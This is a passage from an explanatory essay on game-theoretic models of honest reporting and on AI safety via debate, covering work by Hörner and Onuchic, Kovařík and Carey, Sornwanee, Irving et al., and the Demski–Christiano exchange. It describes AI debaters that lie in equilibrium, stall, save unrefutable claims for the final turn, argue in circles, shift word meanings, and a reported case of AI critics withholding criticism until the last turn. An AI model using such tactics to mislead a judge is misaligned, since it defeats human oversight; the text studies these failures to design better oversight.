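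In the best equilibrium for the inspector, the expert reports the true score and the impostor picks a score at random from the whole range. Suppose the true score is 70 and the gauge reads 40, so the inspector knows the score is between −10 and 90. If the impostor says −30, the gauge reading rules out his report, so she chooses the expert and learns the exact score. If he says 10, both reports are consistent with the reading, and each engineer is equally likely to be the expert.

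If the inspector tossed a coin in such cases, the impostor would report only moderate scores, because a report of 0 passes the gauge half the time and a report of 100 only a quarter of the time. The equilibrium would then break down. She prevents this by tending to favour the more extreme of two reports that pass. When the impostor's report passes, she chooses him about 42% of the time if he said 0 and about 83% of the time if he said 100. Either way, he wins about 21% of the time overall, so he may as well pick his report at random.

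The expert could also exaggerate the score to benefit from this preference, but the gauge sometimes rules out an exaggerated score and never rules out the true one. Hörner and Onuchic prove that he does best by reporting the true score. The inspector chooses the expert 79% of the time and learns the exact score 58% of the time. With a gauge accurate to within 20 points, these figures rise to 91% and 81%.

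Ottaviani and Sørensen's experts had a reason to echo popular opinion because they were rewarded according to what others thought of them. If Hörner and Onuchic's speakers were rewarded the same way, two equally credible reports would have to earn the same reward, and the impostor would go back to moderate scores. Honesty is possible when an inspector has to choose one engineer, because she can favour either of two she finds equally credible.

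The expert may know only part of the truth, and the impostor may know some of it too. Apart from a technical continuity condition, Hörner and Onuchic's proof of honesty requires only that the impostor's information be a blurred copy of the expert's, so that anyone who knew what the expert had seen would learn nothing more about the dam from the impostor. An impostor who has glimpsed the expert's notes meets this condition. If he has instead run a separate test, even a poor one, he may know something the expert doesn't, and the proof no longer applies.

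Hörner and Onuchic prove that no form of debate, even one that lets the engineers question or answer each other, gives the inspector a better chance of choosing the expert than having both report at once. If the expert is honest, the inspector is right exactly when she doesn't choose the impostor, so her interests and the impostor's are directly opposed. Whatever the format, the impostor can claim to be the expert and imitate one. No rule can push his chance of success below the 21% he has when both report at once.

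Speaking in turn can be strictly worse. If the second engineer hears the first and the gauge is accurate to within less than 25 points, the inspector is less likely to choose correctly in every equilibrium with an honest expert. This is probably because an impostor who goes second can name a score close to the expert's, which the gauge will rarely rule out. In Lipman's damages case, hearing the first claim helped the defendant choose which false figure to refute, but here the impostor can't refute anything, and hearing the expert first gives him the information he lacked.

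This limit depends on the inspector having to choose one of the two engineers. Hörner and Onuchic note that the inspector could identify the expert perfectly if she could reject both engineers and commit to a rule in advance, because both engineers know who the expert is.

The model's main application is to people who compare answers from two AI chatbots, only one of which has access to the information needed. In equilibrium, all false answers come from the uninformed chatbot. These answers shift towards what the person already expects if correct answers rarely differ much from the expected one, or if the person trusted that chatbot more from the start.

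### Jurors who speak up only when they disagree

A group can also go wrong even when all its members are sincere and all their evidence is true. Bauer and Haret (2026), in *You All Need to Hear This*, model jurors who each start with a few facts and support whichever verdict more of their facts favour. After each vote, the jurors on the losing side reveal all their facts for that side, while those on the winning side reveal nothing because they see nothing to correct. Everybody considers the new facts and votes again, until nobody has anything to add. The majority's view therefore stands until dissenters overturn it.

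In their first example, five facts support the right verdict and four support the wrong one. Three jurors have three facts each, and two of the jurors favour the right verdict. The third juror reveals two facts for the wrong verdict, which changes the others' minds. The jury is now unanimous and wrong, so nobody has a reason to reveal the facts that support the right verdict.

Large groups don't escape this problem. Suppose there are 100 facts, 60 for the right verdict and 40 for the wrong one, and each juror starts with a random selection of the same size. In a very large group, the first vote is almost certainly right. The dissenters almost certainly have all 40 facts for the wrong verdict between them, and they reveal them all. What happens next depends on how many facts each juror had at the start (Bauer and Haret consider odd numbers, so that no juror is torn):

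| Facts each juror starts with | What a very large group does |
|---|---|
| 39 or fewer | everybody switches to the wrong verdict and stays there |
| 41 to 63 | most switch to the wrong verdict, then a minority reveals the other 60 facts and everybody switches back |
| 69 to 79 | most keep the right verdict |
| 81 or more | nobody ever supports the wrong verdict |

A juror who starts with 39 facts has at most 39 for the right verdict, so the 40 facts on the other side always outweigh them. A juror who starts with more may have enough to hold out, and those who do are the dissenters who speak next. Bauer and Haret's bounds don't settle the cases of 65 and 67 facts.

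In the second row, each juror has 41 facts and can hold out only if all 41 favour the right verdict, which is true of about one juror in ten trillion. Real juries would need to start with far more facts for the recovery to be likely. Bauer and Haret consider the first row more realistic than the others, and in that row the jurors would have done better to vote without talking.

Even if there are enough holdouts, they need a chance to reply. A schedule that ended the discussion after one round would leave the jury with the wrong verdict. Bauer and Haret compare such a schedule to Google Maps, where a business can answer a review but the reviewer can't answer back.

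They also ran simulations in which facts for one side were easier to find than facts for the other. When jurors started with few facts, the group often did better if the facts for the right verdict were somewhat harder to find. Only a minority then supported the right verdict at first, so its supporters were the ones who revealed their evidence.

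## A judge who takes evidence at face value

Bauer and Haret's jurors weighed each new fact and never asked why a colleague had revealed it. Economists call this *selection neglect*. The judge is right to believe each item of evidence, but she treats the collection as if nobody had selected it.

Many people reason this way even when they know how the evidence was chosen. In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) asked participants to estimate the average of six numbers, each equally likely to be 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 or 150. They saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. A computer then showed them every other number on the side they had guessed, and added some from the other side only if that made fewer than three.

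Suppose the numbers are 130, 110, 150, 130, 50 and 70, and a participant sees the first number, 130, and guesses "above". The program then shows 110, 150 and the other 130. The four visible numbers average 130, but the two hidden ones must be below 100 and so average about 70, which makes 110 the best estimate. Enke found that the typical answers of 60% of participants matched either the correct calculation or one that ignored the hidden numbers completely. An on-screen reminder to think about the numbers they could not see roughly halved this neglect, so many participants had probably not thought of them.

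### When neglect does no harm

A judge who ignores how evidence was selected can still be right if two opponents select it in opposite directions. In *Naive, Biased, Yet Bayesian*, Froeb and Kobayashi (1996) modelled a jury that starts out prejudiced and mistakes the litigants' chosen evidence for a random sample. The jury still reaches the decision it would reach with full information, as long as both litigants choose to produce evidence.

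*Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention* (Cao and Sun, 2026) gives an example of how this works and what can go wrong. The version here applies it to the dam and adds sample sizes. The owner and the neighbour have each run 100 tests of the wall, and each got a score of 9 in 20 tests and a score of 4 in the other 80, so the true average is 5. The inspector averages the scores she sees. The owner shows only his 9s and the neighbour shows only his 4s, so she sees twenty 9s and eighty 4s, which average 5.

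Suppose she tries to be fair by having each side show exactly 20 scores. She sees twenty 9s and twenty 4s and concludes that the average is 6.5. Because both sides show the same number of scores, she can't tell that the owner's good scores are rare.

Cao and Sun therefore recommend giving each test a fixed weight in advance, which its owner loses if he withholds the result. They prove that dividing the total weight equally between the two sides leads to the right average when both have large amounts of evidence from the same source. If the sides' evidence comes from different sources, the right division may be unequal and may depend on the fact the judge is trying to learn.

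### Revealing the world one feature at a time

AI systems that debate a hard question will often know far more than they have time to show. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, define a *debate game* for this situation:

1. Two AI speakers learn the question and the state of the world.
2. They simultaneously choose answers.
3. They take turns making arguments until the debate ends.
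4. The judge may check one thing for herself.
5. She divides a reward between the speakers so that one's gain is the other's loss.
6. The answer of the speaker with the larger reward becomes the outcome.

The *debate error* is the distance between this outcome and the true answer. A debate is *truth-promoting* if the error is zero in every equilibrium, whatever the state.

A *feature debate* is a version of debate simple enough to yield results. The world is a long list of features, and the true answer is a number from 0 to 1 that depends on some of them. Each argument reveals one feature. The speakers do not lie about features, because a rival could point out the lie and the judge could check it. Each speaker makes N arguments, and a coin toss decides who starts.

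The judge starts out knowing how likely each possible world is and updates correctly on every feature she sees, but she ignores why the speakers chose to show it to her. If her final estimate is b and the speakers answered a₁ and a₂, the first speaker's reward is |b − a₂| − |b − a₁|. Each speaker therefore wants their answer to be closer to b than the other's.

Once the answers are fixed, one speaker wants the final estimate b to be high and the other wants it to be low. The estimate is at least as high when the "high" speaker goes last as when the "low" speaker does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the speakers' best answers are exactly those between these two estimates, inclusive. The truth may lie outside this range, since the speakers choose answers to match what the judge will end up believing.

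### Too many facts for the time allowed

If the answer depends on at most N features, the debate is truth-promoting, because either speaker can reveal all of them without the other's help. If the answer depends on even one more feature, the debate can fail completely.

Suppose the dam is sound only if ten components all work, and the inspector thinks each has an even chance of working. In fact all ten work. Each speaker may reveal five facts. The owner shows five working components, while the neighbour reveals only irrelevant facts, such as the colour of the railings. The inspector still gives each of the other five components an even chance, so she puts the chance that the dam is sound at 1 in 32. Both speakers foresee this and answer "3%", although both know that the dam is sound.

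The error can be larger still. If she thought that any one component was almost certain to be faulty, nine working components would leave her nearly sure that the tenth was faulty.

The neighbour can also use his turns to waste the owner's. For example, he might reveal that a component's certificate has expired, which would disqualify the component unless the certificate had been renewed. It has been renewed, but the owner has to use a turn to show this. Before the neighbour spoke, the inspector had no reason to think about the expired certificate or its renewal. If a problem takes several facts to explain away, one such argument can use up several of the owner's turns.

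Under default acceptance, the inspector needs only two speeches to judge the ten components. The owner claims that all ten work, the neighbour cannot show one that doesn't, and the inspector believes the claim. Speakers in a feature debate cannot make a claim about all ten at once because they can only reveal facts one by one. Kovařík and Carey themselves regard broad claims that a rival can test as critical to the success of AI debate.

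### When the last speaker decides

Suppose ten switches control a floodgate. The gate is open if an odd number of switches are on and closed otherwise, so flipping any switch opens or closes it. The inspector believes that each switch has a 1% chance of being on, but all ten are on, so the gate is closed. Each speaker may reveal three facts.

| Switches the inspector has seen, all of them on | Her estimate that the gate is open |
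|---|---|
| 0 | 9% |
| 1 | 92% |
| 2 | 7% |
| 3 | 93% |
| 4 | 6% |
| 5 | 95% |
| 6 | 4% |

Every new switch surprises her and reverses her opinion, and each time she is confident there will be no more surprises. A speaker who likes her current opinion can reveal something irrelevant instead, so the last speaker always gets the opinion he wants. If both speakers play as well as they can, she ends up giving "open" a probability of about 93% if the speaker arguing for it goes last, and about 7% if his rival does. The rarer she thinks it is for a switch to be on, the closer these figures get to 100% and 0%.

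Answers of 90% and 10% are then equally good for the speakers, and whoever goes last earns a reward of 0.8, the distance between the two answers. Kovařík and Carey warn that if reversing the speaking order would greatly change the rewards, the debate is probably far from truth-promoting, because at least one of the speakers' best answers must be wrong by at least half the width of the range. But a debate can pass this test and still fail, as it did with the ten components, where the speaking order made no difference and both speakers gave the same wrong answer.

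Kovařík and Carey note that the first speaker may instead have the advantage in some realistic debates, because an early argument can anchor the judge's opinion or frame the question.

How worrying the floodgate example is depends on whether the inspector's 1% is accurate. If it is, all ten switches will be on about once in a hundred billion billion cases, and a method that fails so rarely is a good one. If she has misjudged how people use the switches, all ten could be on every day.

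Thinking about motives would not help the judge here. Suppose the only speaker wants her to believe that the gate is open, and he shows her one switch that is on. If she takes this at face value, she will be 92% confident that it is open. If she realises that he looked for a switch that was on, she should be 96% confident, because finding one such switch among ten is less of a coincidence than a randomly chosen switch being on, and so gives her less reason to expect others to be on.

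If she thought each switch equally likely to be on or off, her estimate would stay at 50% until she had seen all ten. Either speaker could keep it there by withholding information, so she would learn nothing from the debate, but it would not mislead her either.

### Evidence that adds up

A debate is more stable if each argument has the same force whatever else the judge has heard. Kovařík and Carey model this with a question about a hidden fact, such as whether the dam is sound, where each feature is an independent piece of evidence. The true answer is the probability a judge would assign after seeing all the evidence. Each piece multiplies the odds by a fixed amount, so the speakers show their strongest pieces, and it doesn't matter who goes last.

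The time limit can still mislead the judge. Suppose the odds that the dam is sound start even. The owner has three test results that each multiply the odds by 4, and the neighbour has ten that each divide them by 2. If each has time to show only three, the odds become 64 to 8, and the inspector thinks the dam is 89% likely to be sound. With all thirteen results, the odds would be 64 to 1,024, or about 6%. In the only equilibrium, both speakers answer "89%". If the limit is raised to six results each, the estimate falls to 50%, and at ten it reaches the true 6%.

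A judge who considered how the speakers chose their evidence would be more careful. They show their best results first, so none of the neighbour's remaining results can be stronger than the weakest one he has shown. If the inspector knows that thirteen results exist, she knows that seven are still hidden. In the worst case for the owner, all seven favour the neighbour and each halves the odds, which brings them from 8 to 1 down to 1 to 16. She can't tell whether this is so, but the possibility makes 89% an unsafe conclusion. Kovařík and Carey derive a general bound of this kind. They also show that the judge can end the debate early once the losing speaker could not catch up even if all his remaining arguments were as strong as his last one.

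### Facts that arrive in pieces

One argument may be too short to convey a whole fact. Kovařík and Carey represent this by writing each feature as a binary fraction and letting an argument reveal only the next digit. If a feature is a score from 0 to 1, the judge learns from the first digit which half of the range it is in, from the second which quarter, and so on.

The speakers can then get close to the truth without revealing everything, provided that some features matter much more than others. Suppose the answer can vary by at most L in total, with at most half of that due to the first feature, a quarter due to the second, an eighth due to the third, and so on. Either speaker can then narrow down the answer alone, by revealing a digit of feature 1, then one each of features 1 and 2, then one each of features 1, 2 and 3, and so on. After n(n + 1)/2 arguments each, the error is at most L(n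 + 2)/2ⁿ⁺¹. That is about 11% of L after 15 arguments each and 0.6% after 55. (The paper states a simpler bound, L/2^⌊√N⌋, but its proof does not establish that for short debates.)

A stalling speaker cannot prevent this, because his rival does not need his help. The floodgate doesn't meet the condition, because every switch can reverse the answer completely.

### Speakers who choose their answers in turn

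Two speakers in a feature debate may agree on a falsehood because the judge would not believe the truth. *Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) describes a debate in which the speakers could convince the judge of the truth but may all lie anyway.

Several AI speakers know the right answer to a question. Each speaker gets a payoff of 1 if the judge chooses it as the source of her answer, plus a small amount ε if her answer is right. The amount ε is negative if the speaker would slightly prefer the judge to be wrong.

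The speakers can always find evidence for any answer, true or false. Each piece of evidence for a false answer multiplies that answer's odds by e (about 2.7), and each piece for the true answer multiplies its odds by e^(1 + λ). λ measures how much easier the true answer is to support than a false one, and it is negative if the true answer is harder to support. The judge adds up the evidence without asking who selected it or why.

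One speaker is not enough to ensure that the judge reaches the truth. Suppose she starts out 95% sure of a false answer and will hear one piece of evidence. With λ = 0.1, evidence for the truth would only triple its odds, from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 6, and she would still reject it. A speaker who wants to be chosen therefore gives her the false answer she already believes. If she heard more evidence, the speaker could convince her of the truth, but a speaker with a negative ε could use the additional evidence to make her more certain of the false answer.

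Sornwanee therefore considers n speakers who commit to answers one after another, each hearing the earlier ones. If they all agree, the judge must accept their answer and picks one of them at random as its source. If they disagree, each speaker presents one piece of evidence for its own answer in every round. At the end, the judge takes the answer that seems most likely and picks one of the speakers who gave it.

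With two possible answers and enough rounds, the answer with more speakers arguing for it wins, because those speakers produce more evidence. If both answers have the same number of speakers, the true answer wins when λ is positive.

### Why two speakers tell the truth

Suppose λ = 0.1 and ε = −0.1, so the truth is slightly easier to support and the speakers slightly prefer the judge to be wrong. There are two speakers, P and Q, and P answers first. If both give the winning answer, each has a 50% chance of being picked.

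| P's answer | Q's answer | Judge's answer | P's payoff | Q's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | true | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| true | false | true | 0.9 | −0.1 |
| false | true | true | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| false | false | false | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Whatever P answers, Q does better to tell the truth. If P lies, Q can contradict it, win the debate and be the only possible choice. P foresees this and tells the truth too. Both would be better off if they both lied, but P cannot rely on Q to lie.

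### Why three speakers all lie

If a third speaker, R, answers last, two speakers always outnumber one, so the small advantage of the truth no longer decides the outcome.

| What P and Q answered | R's payoff for the truth | R's payoff for the falsehood | R's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| both true | 0.23 | −0.1 | true |
| one true, one false | 0.4 | 0.5 | false |
| both false | 0 | 0.33 | false |

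When P and Q disagree, R decides which answer wins, and its chance of being picked is one half whichever it chooses. So even a slight preference for a wrong answer is enough to make R lie.

Q takes this into account. If P has told the truth, Q gets 0.23 by agreeing, because R then agrees too, and 0.5 by lying, because R then joins Q. If P has lied, Q gets 0.33 by lying too and nothing by telling the truth, because R would side with P. So Q lies in both cases. P would be alone if it told the truth, so it lies as well. All three give the same false answer, so no debate takes place and the judge has to accept it.

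Sornwanee proves that this pattern holds for larger groups. If λ is positive and ε is negative, every speaker tells the truth when n is even and lies when n is odd. The reverse theorem shows that if λ is negative and ε is positive, every speaker tells the truth when n is odd and lies when n is even. In the reverse case with two speakers, equal numbers favour the falsehood, so Q can defeat a truthful P by contradicting it. With three, R's slight goodwill makes it side with the truth when P and Q disagree.

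The same steps settle the two combinations that the theorems leave out:

| | Truth easier to support | Falsehood easier to support |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers slightly prefer a right answer | truth for any n | truth if n is odd |
| Speakers slightly prefer a wrong answer | truth if n is even | falsehood for any n |

The debate's outcome depends on which answer is easier to support if the number of speakers is even, and on what the speakers want if it is odd. Someone who trusts the evidence more than they trust the AI systems should therefore use an even number of speakers.

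This advice depends on several assumptions. There are only two possible answers, so the proof can work by counting the speakers on each side. The parameters must satisfy |λ| < 1/n and |ε| < 1/n². The debate must be long enough to overcome the judge's initial opinion. If she starts 90% sure of one answer and λ is 0.1, it must last at least 22 rounds. Every speaker must know the truth, have the same ε and expect all later speakers to reason perfectly. If the judge consults four systems and one fails to answer, the other three may switch from telling the truth to lying.

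### What a less trusting judge could do

If a judge knew that three slightly hostile speakers were reasoning in this way, she could conclude that their unanimous answer was false and, since there are only two answers, that the other was right. But the rules do not let her choose an answer that no speaker proposed. Requiring her to take the opposite of every unanimous answer would not reliably fix this, because the speakers would foresee it and might answer differently.

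If the judge can tell how strong each piece of evidence is, she could do better by comparing the average strength of the evidence for each answer instead of the amount. In the debate with three speakers, the lone truthful speaker loses because the other two produce twice as much evidence. But the judge knows that speakers can find evidence for anything, so the amount of evidence for an answer mostly reflects how many speakers chose it. When the truth is easier to support, comparing averages lets the true answer win every disagreement, even against a large majority.

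With that rule, R would gain by contradicting P and Q if they both lied, because it would win alone and get 0.9 instead of 0.33. P and Q would rather tell the truth than be contradicted, so all three would tell the truth. The same reasoning applies to any larger number of speakers, odd or even. If the falsehood were easier to support, a judge following this rule would pick the false answer every time, so the judge has to know whether the truth or the falsehood is easier to support.

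Sornwanee's speakers compete to be chosen, but none of them cares much which answer the judge accepts. If their interests in the answer conflicted, at least one would have a reason to object to a unanimous lie, but that speaker would also need a judge whom one speaker could persuade against several others.

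## What to infer from unchallenged claims in AI debate

In Kovařík and Carey's feature debates, the speakers can only reveal facts. In the proposal that started research on AI debate, they make claims instead. The judge can check very few of these claims, so she has to decide how much to believe the ones nobody challenged.

### Training two AI systems to argue

Developers often train AI systems by rewarding behaviour that a person approves of, but this method stops working when the person can't tell good work from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) suggested training systems to win debates instead. The format is much like Kovařík and Carey's debate game, with short statements and a human judge. Both speakers can be copies of the same model.

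The judge might be told to pick the speaker who said "the most useful true thing". If lying in this game is harder than refuting a lie, training should push both speakers towards honest answers. People could then ask the trained system questions without holding a debate. Beth Barnes, who worked on debate at OpenAI, told the podcast AXRP (2021) that a debate's transcript is evidence for the winning answer only because of this training. A single debate between untrained systems gives no particular reason to believe the winner.

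Suppose two AIs are debating where someone should go on holiday. The first says Alaska and the second says Bali, which sounds warmer. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The debate ends when one speaker gives up because it sees no way to change the judge's mind again. If the first speaker had switched from Alaska to Hawaii, it should have lost, because Bali was enough to rebut Alaska. The speakers follow one line of argument rather than list everything that bears on the choice, and the judge relies on them to have picked the line that matters.

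Following a single line of argument can settle questions far too big for the judge. Suppose a speaker says how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (a little over a million) and gives the count for each half of that range. If the two counts add up to the total but the total is wrong, at least one of them must be wrong too, so the rival names that half. The speaker splits it again, and after 20 splits they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to add pairs of counts and check whether one number is prime.

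Irving and colleagues generalise this with an analogy from computer science. Let H be a fast program that stands in for the judge. If one speaker offers x in answer to question q and H checks it, the speaker can win when some x passes the check, written ∃x H(q, x). Questions of this kind form the class NP. If a rival may reply with y, the first speaker can win when some x passes whatever the rival says, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y). With enough alternating statements, perfectly played debates can settle every question in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

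The 2018 paper already relies on a form of default acceptance. In one of its games, two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is, in front of a judge who can't see it. Each may reveal one pixel to the judge. If one falsely says that a certain pixel is green, the other can reveal it and win, so leaving it hidden amounts to admitting that the claim is true.

Later designs have changed the rules. The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes a design in which the judge weighs the entire argument instead of looking for one decisive point. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) presents a new protocol with mathematical guarantees.

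### Two rules for the judge

Telling a judge to decide by "the most useful true thing" gives her little guidance when she doesn't know what is true. In *How should AI debate be judged?*, Abram Demski (2020) looked for an alternative rule that would make honesty the equilibrium, give the speakers useful feedback before they reach it, and be simple enough for a person to follow.

One candidate, from competitive school debating, is the backward procedure that Caminada's labels describe, in which a statement stands unless somebody refutes it and nobody refutes the refutation. Demski dismissed it in a sentence, saying it rewards whoever gets the last word. The last word did no harm in Lipman's model, because nobody there could refute a true claim. But AI speakers argue in words, and a false objection looks much like a sound one if nobody has time to answer it.

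Paul Christiano, one of the authors of the 2018 proposal, replied with a rule that depends on how much time is left:

- If nobody challenges a statement and there is time for N more steps, the judge assumes that the speaker could have defended it in a debate of N steps.
- If somebody challenges it, the rest of the debate is about that statement alone, and whoever wins that dispute wins the debate.
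- If no time is left, the judge makes her best guess from what she has heard. The lack of a challenge tells her nothing.

An example that Demski uses shows the difference. The judge can add only two numbers at a time, and the speakers argue about the sum of 14, 9, 17, 10, 12, 8, 15 and 6, which is 91. The first speaker says it is 92, because the first four numbers make 50 and the last four make 42. The second says the last four make only 41. The first insists on 42, because 12 and 8 make 20 while 15 and 6 make 22. The second answers that 15 and 6 make 21.

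| Where the debate ends | School-debate rule | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|---|
| After the first speech | 92 stands | the judge has to guess |
| After the second | 92 falls | the judge has to guess, since she can't add four numbers |
| After the third | 92 stands | 92 falls, because she can see that 15 and 6 don't make 22 |
| After the fourth | 92 falls | 92 falls |

The verdict changes with every speech under the school-debate rule. The verdict after the second speech is correct only because the liar happened to go first. Under Christiano's rule, the judge never accepts 92 just because time ran out.

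His rule also lets her accept claims she can't check. Suppose the first speaker had opened with the truth, 50 and 41, and the second had challenged nothing. Three speeches would have remained, exactly enough to expose a lie about either half. The judge could therefore accept 91 after adding only 50 and 41. She needs two more speeches each time the list doubles, so 18 are enough for 1,024 numbers.

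The reliability of this inference depends on the speakers' skill. Christiano said that it doesn't hold at the start of training, when a rival may miss an obvious lie. Even at the end of training, silence shows only that neither speaker expected to gain much from challenging the claim. He called it an open research question how much a judge can conclude from two conflicting answers that could each survive a debate of a given length.

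### Claims made just before the end

Demski objected that speakers who know when the debate will end can save an indefensible claim for the last speech. One speech earlier, they can make a claim that nobody could expose in a single reply, and the same argument applies to each earlier speech, back towards the opening.

Christiano answered that such claims should get no credit. If a speaker's last words are "X because Y and Z", the judge should accept X only if Y, Z and the step from them to X are all self-evident to her. Otherwise she should prefer a speaker who says "I don't know but I suspect X" to one who is certain of X.

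A less strict judge gives speakers a reason to save arguments for the end. According to *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* (2026), AI critics in a recent training experiment held back their most valuable criticism until the final turn. The post notes that American policy debate, a school and college format, bars new arguments from the last four speeches. A commenter suggested letting either speaker give up some of its reward for another round, so that it could answer a late argument. Irving and colleagues had already proposed detecting the problem by asking for the judge's opinion at several points. If each new statement still reverses that opinion near the end, the debate isn't working.

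Demski suggested a different fix: end the debate at random, with the same chance of stopping after every speech, so that nobody could plan a safe lie for the last turn. Christiano thought that debate wouldn't work at all under this rule. He didn't explain why, but the list of numbers suggests a reason. If each speech has a one in four chance of being the last, the debate will continue for three more speeches on average, however long it has already run. A lie that takes three speeches to expose goes unexposed more than half the time, and one about 1,024 numbers, which takes 17, goes unexposed more than 99% of the time. With a fixed length, the judge knows which claims had enough time to be tested.

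### When the judge knows who is lying

If a skilled first speaker may choose any answer, it will choose the best one, leaving the second speaker to defend a worse one. Demski pointed out that a judge who knows this will expect the second speaker's objections to be false and give them little weight. The first speaker can then get away with careless or dishonest arguments, so the feedback gets worse as the speakers improve.

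The discussion produced several remedies:

- *Hide who answered first.* Demski thought this mostly solved the problem, but the speakers might give the order away, especially if they could inspect each other's internal workings and show the judge what they found.
- *Assign sides on a yes-or-no question.* Vanessa Kosoy had assumed that debates would work like this. The judge then can't tell in advance which side is right. The drawback is that for many complex questions the best answer is "it depends" or "both are wrong".
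- *Let the speakers defend unrelated claims.* This was Scott Garrabrant's idea. The judge decides which speaker defended its claim better, so neither has to take whatever answer the other left over. Demski thought that it resolved his objection completely, at the cost of a more complicated way of getting answers out of the trained system.

The speakers could also answer at the same time, but copies of one model will often give the same answer. They then have nothing to argue about, and the debate contributes little to their training. Rohin Shah suggested discarding such cases and sampling new answers. Demski worried that training might remove the randomness that makes two copies differ, long before their shared answer was any good. Shah replied that developers could at first reward the speakers for giving different answers, then gradually withdraw the reward. Demski agreed that some version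 of this would probably work.

Kosoy was less troubled by identical answers. They give both speakers a reward of zero, and a learning system can keep looking for something that earns more.

### Arguments that rest on nothing

A dishonest speaker may also avoid saying anything the judge could check. In Demski's version of the dispute about the list, the first speaker says "92" and refuses to give the sum of each half, because any detail would give its rival something to attack. The second speaker gives both sums, the first calls it a liar, and the judge sides with the first because first speakers are usually right.

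Christiano replied that under his rule, a speaker who justifies its answer should beat one who neither justifies its own answer nor challenges the other's. A dishonest justification may succeed at first, but the other speaker will eventually learn to challenge it.

The remaining case is a justification that never reaches anything the judge can check. Demski imagined a speaker who supports A with B, B with C and, many steps later, Z with A. If the circle is longer than the debate, the rival can't trace it back to A. An endless chain of reasons would have the same effect. Christiano again answered that the judge should be unsure of the last claim she hears if she can't verify it. She should then be unsure of everything that depends on that claim, so the speaker gains little by arguing in a circle.

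This protects the judge from false confidence, but it doesn't give her the right answer. If the honest speaker's argument is also too long to reach something she can check, she will be equally unsure of both. Demski remained sceptical that people can break most hard questions into small checkable steps. His later essay, *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, argues for debate without assuming that they can, and proposes rewards under which one speaker's gain need not be the other's loss.

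### A judge who says what she thinks

Kosoy proposed that the judge report her honest opinion. If she gives one answer a 70% chance of being right and the other 20%, the speaker defending the first answer gets a reward of 0.5 and the other speaker gets −0.5. Silence has no official meaning under this proposal, so an unchallenged claim counts only as much as the judge believes it.

Demski had already considered this rule and found that it gives poor feedback. Early in training both speakers argue badly, so catching one in a lie is weak evidence of whose answer is right, and an honest judge has no reason to punish the liar. An honest judge who distrusts both speakers also can't determine the sum of a long list, because she hears only a series of totals that she has no reason to believe.

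Kosoy suggested dealing with the first problem by starting the speakers off with human debates and other data about how people judge, so that they don't have to learn everything from wins and losses. The second problem arises only if debate has to handle arguments too long for a person to take in. Kosoy thought debate would be useful even without such arguments, because an AI system could find understandable answers much faster than people could. Demski said that these changes, together with assigning sides in advance, greatly reduced his worries. Christiano cared mostly about the more ambitious version, in which the judge accepts conclusions whose full justification she could never read.

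The two rules may end up giving the same result. If debate works and the judge knows it, she will believe the claims that survive. But as Kosoy noted, a judge who keeps hearing good answers may get used to giving high marks and stop looking closely at the arguments.

### Cross-examination

Christiano's rule assumes that everybody knows what a claim means. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues (2020) found in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that this assumption often fails. In trials at OpenAI, people played the part of the AI debaters and argued about physics puzzles, one defending the right answer and the other a wrong one. The aim was for judges to be right more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. In free-form debates, dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered attention away from their weak points, and even clever judges who spent about an hour on a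 debate were not reliable.

Barnes and colleagues therefore divided the debate into rounds. Each speaker supports its position with two to four short claims, and both then raise objections. A speaker can concede an objection or challenge it, and one challenged objection becomes the subject of the next round. The last round decides the debate.

This made it harder to change the subject, but dishonest speakers could still change what their words meant. Suppose a speaker claims that there are five primes up to 10, three between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. There are only four. If the rival challenges the first count, the speaker lists 2, 3 and 5, and if the rival challenges the second, the speaker lists 5 and 7. The speaker can defend either count by including 5 in whichever range is under attack.

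Cross-examination lets the rival question a copy of the speaker as it was at an earlier point, before it knew which part the rival would attack. The rival asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5 and can quote the answer to the judge:

- If the copy says no, the second part is false, because only 7 is left.
- If it says yes, the two ranges overlap and their counts don't add up to the total.
- If different copies give different answers, the rival can show the judge the contradiction.

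If only one word were vague, the rival could ask about it in the debate itself. But in one puzzle about a melting iceberg with an air bubble inside, almost every phrase had several reasonable meanings. "The iceberg" could include the air or leave it out, and the speaker could switch between the two depending on which step the rival attacked. Explaining these ambiguities would have used up the judge's time. Cross-examination takes place outside the main debate, so the judge reads only the answers a speaker chooses to quote.

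Developers can copy an AI system but not a human speaker, so debates between people need a substitute for copying. Barnes and colleagues suggested going back to the earlier round when an answer seems to have shifted, fixing the answer and replaying the debate from there. In another version, which they had not tested, a teammate who has been out of the room answers the same question.

The people who wrote the judge's instructions for unchallenged claims were not satisfied with them. Under these instructions, if a debate ends early because the speakers concede every objection, the judge should assume that each objection was probably valid and that there was no obvious objection to anything else. But a speaker with a 10% chance of winning gains by raising any objection with a better chance than that, even a weak one. The rival will contest it only if that offers better odds than conceding it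 and continuing, so a concession may show only that the objection wasn't worth contesting.

The judge is also told that at least one speaker is completely honest, so she may believe whatever both agree on. This assumption is false when both are lying, as they often will be early in training. Barnes and colleagues argued that it is harmless once training is complete, as long as an honest speaker beats every dishonest one more than half the time. It could still slow training, because a judge who rewards only perfect honesty may not reward a speaker for lying a little less than before.

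Cross-examination also works only if the honest speaker knows what to ask. If an argument is so long that neither speaker can find its mistake, it counts as correct under the rules.

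## Debate protocols with proofs that honesty wins

In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano reported that dishonest debaters could often build long arguments in which an honest opponent couldn't find the mistake, even with cross-examination. They had no way to stop this, and it became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

### A false claim in 1,024 parts

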